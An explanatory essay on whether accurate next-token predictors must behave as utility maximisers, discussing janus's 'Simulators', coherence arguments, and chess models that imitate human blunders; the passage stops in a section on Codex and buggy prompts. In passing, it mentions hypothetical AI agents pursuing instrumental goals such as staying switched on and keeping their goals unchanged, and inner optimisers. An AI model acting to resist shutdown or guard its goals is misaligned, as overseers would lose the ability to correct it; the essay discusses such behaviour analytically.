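# Accurate Sequence Simulators, Expected Utility and the Depiction of Hapless Agents

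## What a sequence simulator is, and the argument that it need not maximise utility

A sequence simulator is a model that predicts the next item in a sequence and generates new sequences by feeding its own predictions back in. The items can be chess moves, musical notes or words. Large language models, which underlie chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin as sequence simulators of text. Much of the older theory of advanced AI instead assumed a machine that has a goal and picks whatever action best serves it. Decision theorists call the idealised version an expected-utility maximiser.

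It is disputed whether a very accurate sequence simulator must behave like an expected-utility maximiser. One reason for doubt is that a model that predicts human lives well will write about hapless agents, who often fail at their own aims because they misjudge things, lack information or have bad luck.

### From prediction to simulation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, developers run the model over real text and, at each position, compute a penalty called the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine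 its behaviour, to reduce the penalty.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. A model with the lowest possible log loss would give each token a probability equal to how often it follows the preceding text in the source of the data. A model that has had only this training is a base model. Post-training, the later stage that uses examples and rewards, turns it into an assistant.

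This predictor becomes a simulator when a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a story. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job as vice-president, but she does not know that he has been pursuing the same job for months. The model's continuation ends with David putting his own ambitions first and giving her a lukewarm reference, which leaves her little chance of getting the job.

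The model also uses each token the loop adds to predict the next one. Once David has chosen his ambitions, a glowing reference becomes improbable. If the opening had mentioned that Linda got the job, the same model would have predicted quite different events. This narrowing of predictions by earlier text is called conditioning, and the opening text that a user supplies is called the prompt.

The example also shows why it matters to distinguish the model from the characters in its output. Linda and David want incompatible things, and the model generated the words for both. The story turns out as David wants and not as Linda wants, but it would be odd to infer that the model was on David's side. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the language model itself but sensible to attribute them to the characters, since a reader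 who knows what David wants can predict what he will do.

Accurate prediction does not quite guarantee faithful simulation. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If every factor is exactly right, generated texts have the same distribution as real ones, but small errors can add up. *Two problems with simulators as a frame*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes a model that gives a 1 per cent probability at every step to a junk token that never occurs in real text, and scales down its other predictions to match. This raises the loss on real text by −log 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. When the model generates a text of 1,000 tokens, the junk token appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99996. From that point on, the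 model is continuing a text unlike anything in its training data, and nothing it does there affects its loss. Statements about perfect predictors therefore apply only roughly to real models, and less well as texts get longer.

### Expected utility and the coherence argument

An expected-utility maximiser gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Suppose Linda must choose between applying for the vice-president's post and asking for a smaller promotion where she already works. She values the post at 100, the smaller promotion at 40 and staying where she is at 0. She puts her chance of getting the post at 30 per cent and the promotion at 90 per cent. Applying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, and asking for the promotion has one of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36, so a maximiser would ask for the promotion.

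A utility maximiser can still be hapless, because it may have wrong information (Linda does not know about David) or lose a good bet. But it cannot see that one option has the higher expected utility and then choose the other, which people often do.

The usual reason for expecting a capable machine to maximise expected utility is the coherence argument. It holds that others can lead an agent into a sure loss if its choices fit no utility function, so capable agents will come to fit one. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, this person swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and then pays a small sum to swap B for A, which leaves them with the original item and less money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment, made a similar case for expected utility in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*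 (2017). *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects statements of the general claim, including that any system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser or throws away resources, and argues that no theorem says this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage establish that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. They don't establish that capable agents will satisfy those axioms, and money-pump arguments for that conclusion rely on assumptions that may be false.

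Even if the coherence argument is sound, it applies to whoever holds the preferences and makes the trades, and in a generated text that is the character. Suppose the man with the circular preferences appears in a story. If people like him tend to pay for the last swap, the accurate prediction is that he pays. This leaves the character poorer but takes nothing from the model, whose log loss would be worse if it made him shrewder than such people are. To apply the argument to the model, one would first have to show that the model has something of its own to lose.

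### The argument of "Simulators"

In September 2022, about three months before the release of ChatGPT, a pseudonymous writer called janus published "Simulators", an essay about what kind of thing a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 is. Janus wrote it while at the AI safety company Conjecture. Theorists had sorted imagined AI systems into four types: agents, which pursue a goal; oracles, which answer questions truthfully; genies, which carry out commands; and tools, which do one particular task. GPT-3 could pass for any of these with the right prompt, but it had not been trained to be any of them. Given a question, it might answer it, or it might continue a story in which somebody asks that question. If the person speaking in the text would probably say something false, a false statement is the better prediction of what comes next.

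The essay's central claim, which janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any aims and any degree of skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power".

The name refers to an older thesis from Bostrom (2012), who argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes", so that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom allows that a very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, and he does not claim that it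 would be easy to give a machine any goal one likes.

To get from Bostrom's thesis to the prediction thesis, janus adds the premise that agents are in principle predictable. If an agent with a given aim and level of skill could exist, and a predictor could work out what it would do next, then running that predictor in a sampling loop can simulate the agent step by step. Bostrom attributes the intelligence and the goal to the same agent, whereas janus attributes the power to the predictor and the goal and skill (or lack of it) to the character. The predictor's ability therefore limits how skilled the character can be, but does not stop the character from being less skilled than the predictor. A model has to be able to find grandmaster-level chess moves to write a grandmaster's game. To write a beginner's game, it has to predict how beginners go wrong, and being good at chess does not prevent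 that.

The thesis concerns what a predictor *can* depict. The stronger claim that an accurate model *must* depict weak agents also depends on the data and the scoring rule. If the people in the source text often blunder, a model that rarely predicts blunders gives them too little probability, and log loss penalises it for that. In a note, janus also states the assumption that training has produced a predictor, and not a system that picked up some other goal.

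The essay then argues that a utility function poorly describes the best predictor of human text. The people in the text rarely act optimally for their goals, because they have limited time to think, follow habits and norms, and change their minds. A utility function that made all their recorded choices optimal would need so many special clauses that it would hardly be shorter than the record.

Their aims also conflict. Human text contains the speeches of rival candidates and the briefs of both parties to a lawsuit, and a model has to predict each side equally well. Sometimes opposed aims appear in the same paragraph, as with Linda and David. One could write a utility function for each person, but a single function for the whole corpus would have to favour incompatible things from one line to the next.

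A large share of predictions, such as the year in a timestamp (one of janus's examples), aren't about anyone's action in any useful sense. Getting such tokens right improves the model's picture of how the world is arranged, but serves no related goal.

The remaining reason, as janus puts it, is that utility maximisers are not supposed to become more random because they are unsure. Suppose that after a certain sentence 60 per cent of writers continue with "yes" and 40 per cent with "no". Someone paid for each correct guess should always guess "yes", and will be right 60 per cent of the time. A model scored by log loss does best to report probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and the sampling loop will then write "no" in 40 per cent of runs. If these samples are treated as guesses about what a new writer will say, only 52 per cent are right (0.6² + 0.4²). This is a good reason not to treat the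 generated text as a series of attempts to be right. It is less convincing about the forecast itself, since reporting 60 and 40 is exactly what a maximiser would do if its utility were the score.

These reasons depend on the data being human text. If developers trained the same kind of model only on the choices of a single agent that always took its best option, the most accurate predictor would reproduce a maximiser's choices. janus lists a case of this kind among the essay's open questions. The argument therefore establishes only that accuracy alone does not make a predictor a maximiser, since an accurate model's behaviour depends on what it predicts.

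janus does not deny that some utility function can always be made up to fit a simulator's behaviour, but claims that it would explain nothing. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, a few patterns may seem to move with purpose. But the rule refers only to the neighbours of each cell, and explaining the whole grid as the pursuit of a goal would add complexity for no gain.

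### The comparison with the laws of physics

janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, because it is one rule that applies at every step, and compares its characters to things that exist under those laws, some of which have goals. When a student fails an exam, the laws of physics govern every movement of the student's pen, but nobody concludes from this that the laws lack knowledge of the course material. Another student passes the same exam under the same laws.

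A wrong answer shows how the model continues one particular text, and a different prompt may lead it to simulate a more capable character. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. janus describes a user who told GPT-3 to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself and then immediately got the correct answer.

The comparison with physics works better for goals than for knowledge. A real student's knowledge of chemistry is in the student's brain, not in the laws of physics. In a language model, most of the chemistry is in the parameters, which correspond to the laws, and a short prompt could not contain it. janus accepts this difference. Physics also acts on the complete state of a system, whereas a page of text is partial evidence about a situation, and the model has to infer the rest.

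Ordinary prediction training gives a model no incentive to steer the text towards passages that are easy to predict, try to improve itself, or resist a shutdown. The text comes from the dataset, the model's own output never becomes its input during training, and no part of the score depends on what a prediction brings about. janus therefore objects to the rival picture of the model as an agent, something like an actor whose one desire is to play every part accurately, because such an actor should want to do all of these things.

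janus contrasts next-token predictors with image generators that learn by fooling a second network trained to tell real pictures from fakes. One of these generators, which draws anime characters, always puts them in poses that hide the hands. Hands are hard to draw, and a generator that chooses its own pictures lowers its risk by leaving them out. A next-token predictor can't leave things out this way, because it must put a probability on whatever the real text contains. Training does adjust the computation at early tokens partly to help with later predictions in the same text, though. The model can therefore learn to prepare for later tokens, but it still can't influence what they are.

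### The dispute over the word

On the reading of "simulator" that best fits the essay, the text so far is the state of the simulation, the model is the rule that takes one state to the next, and adding one token is a single step. This leaves open how the network computes the step. Some readers took the word to mean that the network holds a replica of the world, or of a writer's mind, and runs it forward to find the next word. Critics objected that networks very probably solve many prediction problems by other means. They are likely right, but the essay's argument does not need the replica. Weather forecasting is similar. Conventional programs divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate the physics of each, while DeepMind's GraphCast predicts from patterns it learned from past weather, yet both produce a simulated week of weather.

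*Two problems with simulators as a frame* raises a subtler objection, that even the output does not come from one simulated world. Its example is a news item that opens with John McCain, the American senator, tending bar at a seedy nightclub. One OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 90 per cent to this coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, but the opening did not show which of the paper's writers wrote it or when it appeared. The model's next-token probabilities are an average over all the authors and occasions that could have produced the opening, weighted by how likely each one is. The essay therefore favours the term "predictor". A commenter who defends "simulator" replies that the word always meant a distribution over possible worlds, which narrows as the text grows.

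The disagreement is mostly verbal, and the essay's author calls the point narrow. It is still useful, because a character in a generated text may not have one settled aim. Until the text makes clear whether David is loyal or treacherous, the model's predictions cover both, and the question of what David "really" wants has no answer. Yudkowsky's different objection, that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did, concerns what the network may have to do internally.

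### Three meanings of "behaves like a utility maximiser"

People who disagree about whether language models are maximisers often mean different things by the word. The weakest claim is that the behaviour *fits a utility function*, meaning that someone can write down a function on which what the system did scores at least as well as anything else it could have done. This claim is almost trivial, since assigning 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else makes even a stone a maximiser. A predictor also fits a less trivial utility function, minus its expected log loss. Neither description implies that the system would act to stay switched on.

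The claim that the system *pursues outcomes in the world* is much stronger. Marks and colleagues define agency roughly this way, as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. We can test for it by putting obstacles in the system's way. If Linda found another referee and David then looked for a new way to stop her, that would be evidence that he was pursuing an outcome and was not just a lukewarm writer of references. Pursuing outcomes includes instrumental behaviour, which means acting now because it helps to reach a later goal. Bostrom's argument that agents with widely different final goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals unchanged, is also about agents that pursue outcomes. So is most of the worry about AI systems as utility maximisers.

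One can also mean that the system *searches internally for ways to reach a goal*. It generates options, evaluates them against some standard and takes the best. Alignment researchers call such a process inside a trained model an inner optimiser. Search and the pursuit of outcomes can each occur without the other. A chess program searches through millions of positions but has no aims beyond the board, while a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without searching. A language model might search hard for the best prediction of the next token without trying to influence the world, a possibility that janus allows for in a note.

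"Simulators" mainly addresses the pursuit of outcomes. It grants that some utility function will fit the model. It gives good grounds for thinking that prediction training does not reward the model for pursuing outcomes, though the model's characters may pursue them with any degree of competence. It settles very little about inner search, and it assumes that the model learned what the training was meant to teach. Marks and colleagues, writing more than three years later about assistants that have also had post-training, still treat it as an open question whether the model has any source of agency apart from the character. A low log loss cannot settle the question, because the model with the junk token scores almost as well on real text as the model without it, and the difference becomes clear only when the two generate their own text.

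## Chess models that predict human blunders

Chess is a good test of the claim that an accurate predictor must depict weak agents as weak. The players have a clear aim, a rating summarises each player's skill, and websites have recorded more than a billion games between people of every level. Strong chess programs can also measure how much each move worsened the player's position.

### What it costs to flatter a player

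Suppose that in a certain kind of position a player finds the right move 20 per cent of the time and blunders the other 80 per cent. A model has to give a probability for the right move before it sees what the player does. If it gives q, its log loss is −ln q when the player finds the move and −ln(1 − q) when the player blunders. The expected loss is therefore

L(q) = −0.2 ln q − 0.8 ln(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. Four possible forecasts compare as follows.

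| Forecast for the right move | Loss if the player finds it | Loss if the player blunders | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.86 |

Forecasting the true figure of 20 per cent gives the lowest expected loss, 0.50 nats. A forecast of 90 per cent, which would suit a much better player, has an expected loss of 1.86 nats, because the loss is 2.30 nats in four cases out of five. A forecast of 5 per cent also has a higher expected loss than the true figure, so the model is penalised for underestimating the player as well as for overestimating them.

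The same holds for any number of possible moves. Write pᵢ for the true probability that the player chooses move i, and qᵢ for the probability the model gives it. The expected log loss splits into two parts:

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The term −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the player's choices. It measures how unpredictable the player is, and no forecast can reduce it. The term Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) is the divergence of the forecast from the truth. Because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x = 1, the negative of the divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), is at most Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1). This is at most zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ, which makes log loss a proper scoring rule. In the example, the entropy is 0.50 nats and the flattering forecast adds a divergence of 1.36 nats.

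The formula has no term for the quality of a move. Being able to identify the best move improves a model's score only to the extent that the player tends to play it.

### Sampling and picking the likeliest move

A program that samples its moves from an accurate forecast will blunder in 80 per cent of these positions, as the player does. A program can instead always play the most likely move, which engineers call greedy decoding. If a position has only one tempting blunder, the greedy program will play it every time.

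As with guessing whether a writer will say "yes" or "no", always picking the most likely move matches the player's actual move more often (80 per cent of the time) than sampling does (68 per cent). But it misrepresents a player who finds the right move one time in five, because the simulated player never finds it.

The distortion can also make the player look better than they are. Suppose the same player's 80 per cent chance of error is spread evenly over eight bad moves. Each bad move then has a probability of 10 per cent, and the right move, at 20 per cent, is the most likely. The greedy program therefore always plays the right move, although the player does so only one time in five. It still matches the player's exact move more often than sampling does (20 per cent of the time against 12).

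The usual measure in this field is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most likely move is the one the human played. A model can do well on this measure and still play too strongly or too weakly, so researchers have to sample its moves to find out whether it blunders as often as people do.

### Maia and the weakened engines

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested human move prediction on a large scale. It used games from Lichess, a free chess website where the average rating was then 1525 and about one player in ten was above 2000. The paper's system, Maia, consists of nine neural networks, each trained on 12 million games to predict the next human move. Each network's games were between players in a single 100-point rating band. The lowest band started at 1100 and the highest at 1900.

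They tested Maia on 10,000 other games from each band, leaving out the opening moves and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. They compared it with two very strong programs, Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish searches ahead through possible continuations and evaluates the positions it reaches. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself.

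Stockfish chose the same move as the human in 33 to 41 per cent of positions, and the best version of Leela did so in 46 per cent. The Maia networks scored between 46 and 53 per cent. More importantly, each Maia network was most accurate for players close to the level it was trained on, usually one rating band higher, and less accurate for players rated further above or below. A network with only general chess knowledge would not produce that pattern. Leela's accuracy, for instance, hardly changed with the players' ratings.

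Chess sites usually make Stockfish beatable by limiting how many moves ahead it can search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 such limits and found that every version matched strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. The strongest version was the best of them at predicting even a fairly weak player. Limiting the search makes Stockfish lose about as often as a beginner, but through different moves.

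All the models predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones. This would be expected if there are often many ways to go wrong, as in the example with eight bad moves. Maia still predicted blunders better than Leela did. The researchers also trained a separate network to predict only whether a player was about to blunder. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. This network did clearly better than the simpler methods they compared it with.

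### More information about the player

Maia needed a different network for each skill level. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. It predicted moves more accurately than the original 1100 and 1900 networks in almost every pairing of stronger and weaker players, and those networks lost much of their accuracy outside their own rating bands. This is a very simple form of conditioning, in which one model covers the whole range of skill and the ratings in the input select a part of it.

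Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, went further towards treating chess as text. Their model, Allie, has a language model's architecture, with moves in place of words and two tokens at the start that give the players' ratings. They built each rating token by mixing a "weak" token and a "strong" one, so a player rated 1750 gets an equal blend of the two. Allie's top prediction matched the human's move in 55.7 per cent of test positions.

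The next version of Maia did better with a much smaller network. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that Maia-3 scored 57.1 per cent on the test set that Allie's developers used. The original Maia scored 51.6 per cent, Maia-2 scored 52.0, and GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, scored 53.7.

These figures will never approach 100 per cent, because two people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, and so does one person on different days. But some of what looks like randomness in the players is due to missing context. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) started with a network that was given only the position and the ratings. Adding the last 20 moves raised its accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and adding the clock and the type of game raised it by another 2.4, to 55.2 per cent. The games were slower than those in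 the Maia-3 test, so the totals aren't comparable.

Information about the clock helps most in predicting human moves when players have little time left. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) took the architecture of Maia-3 and added inputs for the time remaining, the time limit and the pace of recent moves. On about 1.5 million positions from May 2026, their larger model matched 56.8 per cent of human moves, compared with 55.5 per cent for Maia-3. The lead grew to 4.9 percentage points where players had less than 5 per cent of their time left.

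The comparison is somewhat unfair to Maia-3, because its developers had removed such hurried positions from its training data. Under Maia-3's own test conditions, the lead is only 0.4 points. Because of this, Dziwniel and Lu also tested their model with clock readings from other, randomly chosen positions, and 4.3 of the 4.9 points disappeared.

### How a model that sees no ratings represents skill

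Language models rarely get a label for a writer's competence, so they have to infer it from the text. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied the equivalent problem in chess by training small language models on the text of 16 million Lichess games, one character at a time. The text listed the moves but not the players' ratings.

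Karvonen looked for a representation of skill using a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The probe used activations from between turns 25 and 35 to distinguish games in which White was rated below 1550 from those in which White was rated above 2050. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the larger model and 69.3 per cent of the time on an untrained network with random weights, so much of the information is easy to extract from the moves, and training accounts for the other 21 percentage points.

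A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Karvonen also tested how changing the activations affected the model's play. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the model's activations while it played against the lowest level of Stockfish. From the normal starting position, this raised the model's score only slightly, from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, with draws counting as half a win. Subtracting the difference instead cut the score to 11.9 per cent, although more than 98 per cent of the model's moves were still legal.

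The effect was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves. The unmodified model scored only 16.7 per cent in these games, and adding the skill vector raised this to 43.2 per cent. The unmodified model probably scored so low because no competent player produces such an opening, so it predicted the moves of incompetent ones. In support of this, the probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 randomly started games as the work of weak players. The 16.7 per cent score was therefore far below what the model could do.

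The experiment measured only results, however. It does not establish that the weakened model made the mistakes beginners make, as opposed to arbitrary ones.

Some evidence suggests that models of human play also represent what weak players overlook. Monroe and colleagues found internal features in Maia-3 that respond to forks (one piece attacking two others) and pins, and are most active on the squares involved. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* also reports that human chess concepts can be read out of networks that imitate players of different levels. A network could therefore represent a fork and still predict that a beginner will miss it. Neither study tested whether networks represent the missed tactic in positions where they predict a blunder.

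### Playing better than the players in the data

A sampled predictor of human chess moves can sometimes outplay everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on Lichess games after removing every player above a certain rating. The models with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

They reached it only at a low sampling temperature. Temperature (T) sharpens or flattens a forecast before a program samples from it, usually by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the forecast is unchanged, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

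The paper proves that sampling at T = 1 cannot beat the best player in the data if every player is equally likely to supply the move in any given position. The forecast with the lowest log loss is then the average of the players' probabilities. If one player finds the right move 30 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, a model that samples from the average finds it 40 per cent of the time. In real games strong players reach different positions from weak ones, so the condition does not strictly hold, and the authors leave the more general case open.

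Lowering the temperature makes the right move more likely when people go wrong in different ways. If a player has a 20 per cent chance of choosing the right move and a 10 per cent chance of choosing each of eight bad moves, the right move's probability rises to 33 per cent at T = 0.5 and 99 per cent at T = 0.1. The same happens if the eight bad moves are the favourite errors of eight different people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote in which each error gets few votes while the good move gets some from everybody.

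Their measurements fit this account. In games played by the model trained only on players rated 1000 or below, the sampled move was Stockfish's first choice 22.6 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 29.6 per cent with T close to zero. Lowering T raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average. Most of the gain came from a few positions in which sampling at T = 1 would have risked a serious mistake.

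Lowering the temperature makes a mistake more likely when most players make the same one. If the model gives a single blunder a probability of 80 per cent and the right move 20 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the right move to 6 per cent. This may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. The authors suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 with random errors added, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They also found that the moves in that model's data were less varied, at least in positions common enough to compare.

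The model's forecast is the same at every temperature. Temperature changes only how moves are chosen from that forecast, and a lower temperature favours common moves, whether good or bad. The extra strength therefore doesn't mean that the model had begun trying to win.

### Predicting a grandmaster and playing to win

AlphaZero plays to win, but it also contains a predictor, a network that starts with random weights. In each position, the network suggests likely moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both to look ahead and choose a move. The program plays whole games against itself this way, and the network then learns to predict the search's moves and the games' results. Because the search chooses better moves than the network would alone, learning to predict them makes the network stronger, which in turn improves the next round of search.

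The search introduces the aim of winning by favouring moves that seem to lead to wins. Training on human games does not push a network towards ever stronger play in this way, because the moves it has to predict stay the same however good it gets. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg point out that 12 million games are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. Each Maia network learned from the same number of games, and the one trained on players rated 1100 learned to predict players at that level.

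Monroe and colleagues trained the same basic design on human games to produce Maia-3, and trained a larger version on games that Leela had played against itself. The larger network added more than 100 rating points to Leela and helped it beat Stockfish in the final of a computer tournament. Both networks learned by predicting moves in a fixed collection of games. Training on Leela's games is close to the case that janus left open, in which the data come from a single agent that nearly always takes its best option, and here accurate prediction does lead to play aimed at winning.

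In most positions, a good predictor of grandmasters' moves would be hard to tell from AlphaZero, because grandmasters usually find strong moves and change their plans when an opponent gets in the way. The two differ where grandmasters tend to go wrong. If a third of grandmasters would fall into a certain trap when short of time, the predictor should fall into it a third of the time when its moves are sampled. AlphaZero may also fall into the trap if its search overlooks something, but its training never rewards it for doing so. A rating in the prompt likewise specifies how well somebody plays, whereas asking for a game that White wins specifies the result.

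People also resign, although a player who cared only about the result never would, since an opponent can always make a mistake. Allie imitates this by treating resignation as one more possible move. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that Allie resigned in 86.4 per cent of the positions in which the human had resigned, and in only 0.1 per cent of the others.

Internally, a model that predicts moves may differ less from one that plays to win. Adding tree search made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting the moves of players rated up to about 1900, but search improved Allie's predictions for players rated 2300 and above. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison is not clean. The pattern is plausible, though, because an expert's move often depends on calculating several moves ahead, and a predictor may have to do some of the same calculation. Evidence that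 a model searches for good moves would therefore not show whether the search is for winning or for predicting an expert's move.

### Telling a predicted blunder from the model's own weakness

When a model gives away a piece, it may have correctly predicted that the player would do so, or it may have failed to detect the threat. We can distinguish these by checking whether the model makes errors in the same kinds of positions as the player it simulates, or by specifying a stronger player and seeing whether the errors go away.

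A good case has to pass both tests. Stockfish with a limited search plays better when someone raises the limit, but its errors are not the ones weak players make. A small network might make very human mistakes only because, like a person in a hurry, it does not look far ahead, and then specifying a stronger player would not improve its play.

Dziwniel and Lu came close to running both tests together, using the clock instead of the rating. They trained two models of 23 million parameters on the same games, but blanked out the clock for one. Then they sampled moves in positions where the human had less than 5 per cent of the time left. The humans had blundered in 11.6 per cent of these positions, compared with 11.4 per cent for the model with the clock and 9.5 per cent for the one without it. When the researchers gave the model with the clock the same boards but changed its input to show a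 comfortable clock and recent pace, its blunder rate dropped to 9.0 per cent. Some of its blunders therefore came from predicting a hurried player's moves, and it could avoid them when the player had time.

The model with the clock also predicted individual moves better in these hurried positions. Its most likely move was the human's move 59.1 per cent of the time, against 56.6 per cent for the model without the clock. Adding bad moves at random could produce a blunder rate of 11.4 per cent, but not this improvement. The main weakness of the evidence is that the blunder rates come from one training run for each model, although the gain in move matching also appeared in three pairs of shorter runs.

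If the model without the clock cannot distinguish hurried players from unhurried ones, its best forecast is an average over both. That average makes hurried players look better than they are and unhurried players look worse. Dziwniel and Lu found errors in both directions. In the most hurried positions, the model's moves were better than the humans' by an average of 0.15 pawns.

Underestimating the blunder rate by this much also adds very little to the log loss. If the chance of a blunder were 11.6 per cent in each of these positions, a forecast of 9.5 per cent would add only about 0.002 nats to the expected loss, compared with 1.36 in the example at the start. A model can therefore slightly underestimate how often every player blunders and still have an excellent score, although a gross underestimate would raise the loss sharply.

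With Allie, the model's own weakness sets the limit. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues put the original Maia and several versions of Allie online, where the models played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The researchers used the results to estimate how strongly each version played against opponents of different levels.

| Version of Allie | Strength against players rated 1100 | Strength against players rated 2500 |
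|---|---|---|
| Sampled moves, set to the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Likeliest move, always set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Set to the opponent's rating, with adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 |

Against weak opponents, the sampled version was only 34 points off its target rating. Raising the rating in its input made it about 1,000 points stronger, so most of its mistakes at the lower level did not come from a lack of ability. Against players rated 2500, it fell 364 points short of its target. Always playing the most likely move closed about a third of this gap, which suggests that sampling noise was only part of the problem.

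The version with adaptive search looks further ahead in positions where a human would think for longer. It closed the gap using only what Allie had learned from human games, so the shortfall without search came from a limit of the model rather than from accurate imitation of the mistakes that players rated 2500 make. This limit is the upper bound in janus's prediction orthogonality thesis. Several players also complained about blunders late in the game, which supports the same conclusion.

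Small errors in the forecast may be enough to cause this, because they add up over a game as they did with the junk token over a long text. If a model gives a 1 per cent probability on every move to a crude blunder that a grandmaster would never make, it will play at least one such blunder in about a third of 40-move games. A beginner will often fail to punish the blunder, but an opponent rated 2500 usually will.

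## Language models that write faulty code, false beliefs and weak characters

A language model that continues a page of text has to infer what sort of person wrote it, much as Karvonen's chess model inferred the players' skill from their moves. Mistakes are good evidence, because a writer who has made one is more likely than average to make another.

### How a mistake changes the forecast

Suppose that a text is a series of answers by either an expert, who gets 5 per cent of answers wrong, or a novice, who gets 50 per cent wrong, and that the two are equally likely. Before any answer appears, the best forecast for an error is the average of the two rates, 27.5 per cent. If the first answer is wrong, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

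P(novice | error) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.25 / 0.275 ≈ 0.91

The chance of another error is then 0.91 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.05, or about 46 per cent. The same calculation works for longer series.

| Answers so far | Probability of the novice | Forecast for an error next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 27.5% |
| One error | 91% | 46% |
| One error, then four correct answers | 43% | 25% |
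| Three correct answers | 13% | 11% |
| Three errors | 99.9% | 50% |

An error multiplies the odds on the novice by ten, since a novice is ten times as likely to make one. A correct answer multiplies the odds on the expert by only 1.9, so it takes four to outweigh one error. A model that left its forecast of an error at 27.5 per cent after seeing one would add about 0.08 nats to its expected log loss on the next answer. Training therefore favours models that give mistakes a higher probability after a mistake, provided they can detect one. The network doesn't need to store a list of possible writers to do this, because any computation that gives the same forecasts gets the same score.

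When a program samples from these forecasts, the model's own output becomes evidence about the writer. The first sampled answer will be wrong in 27.5 per cent of runs, and most of those runs will go on to read like a novice's work. Over many runs the mixture is correct, with half the texts an expert's and half a novice's. But a user who wanted an expert's text can get a novice's because of one wrong answer sampled near the start.

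### Codex and the buggy prompts

OpenAI ran a test of this kind on Codex, a GPT model that it had trained further on code from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes how the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each of 30 programming problems. The bugs were common ones, such as counting one step too few or mistyping a single character. A program with such a bug often runs without an error message and gives a wrong answer.

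Each prompt contained three solved problems, drawn at random from the 30, followed by a new problem. The three solutions were either all correct or all buggy. Codex attempted 158 problems under each condition and also without any examples. The researchers tested its programs.

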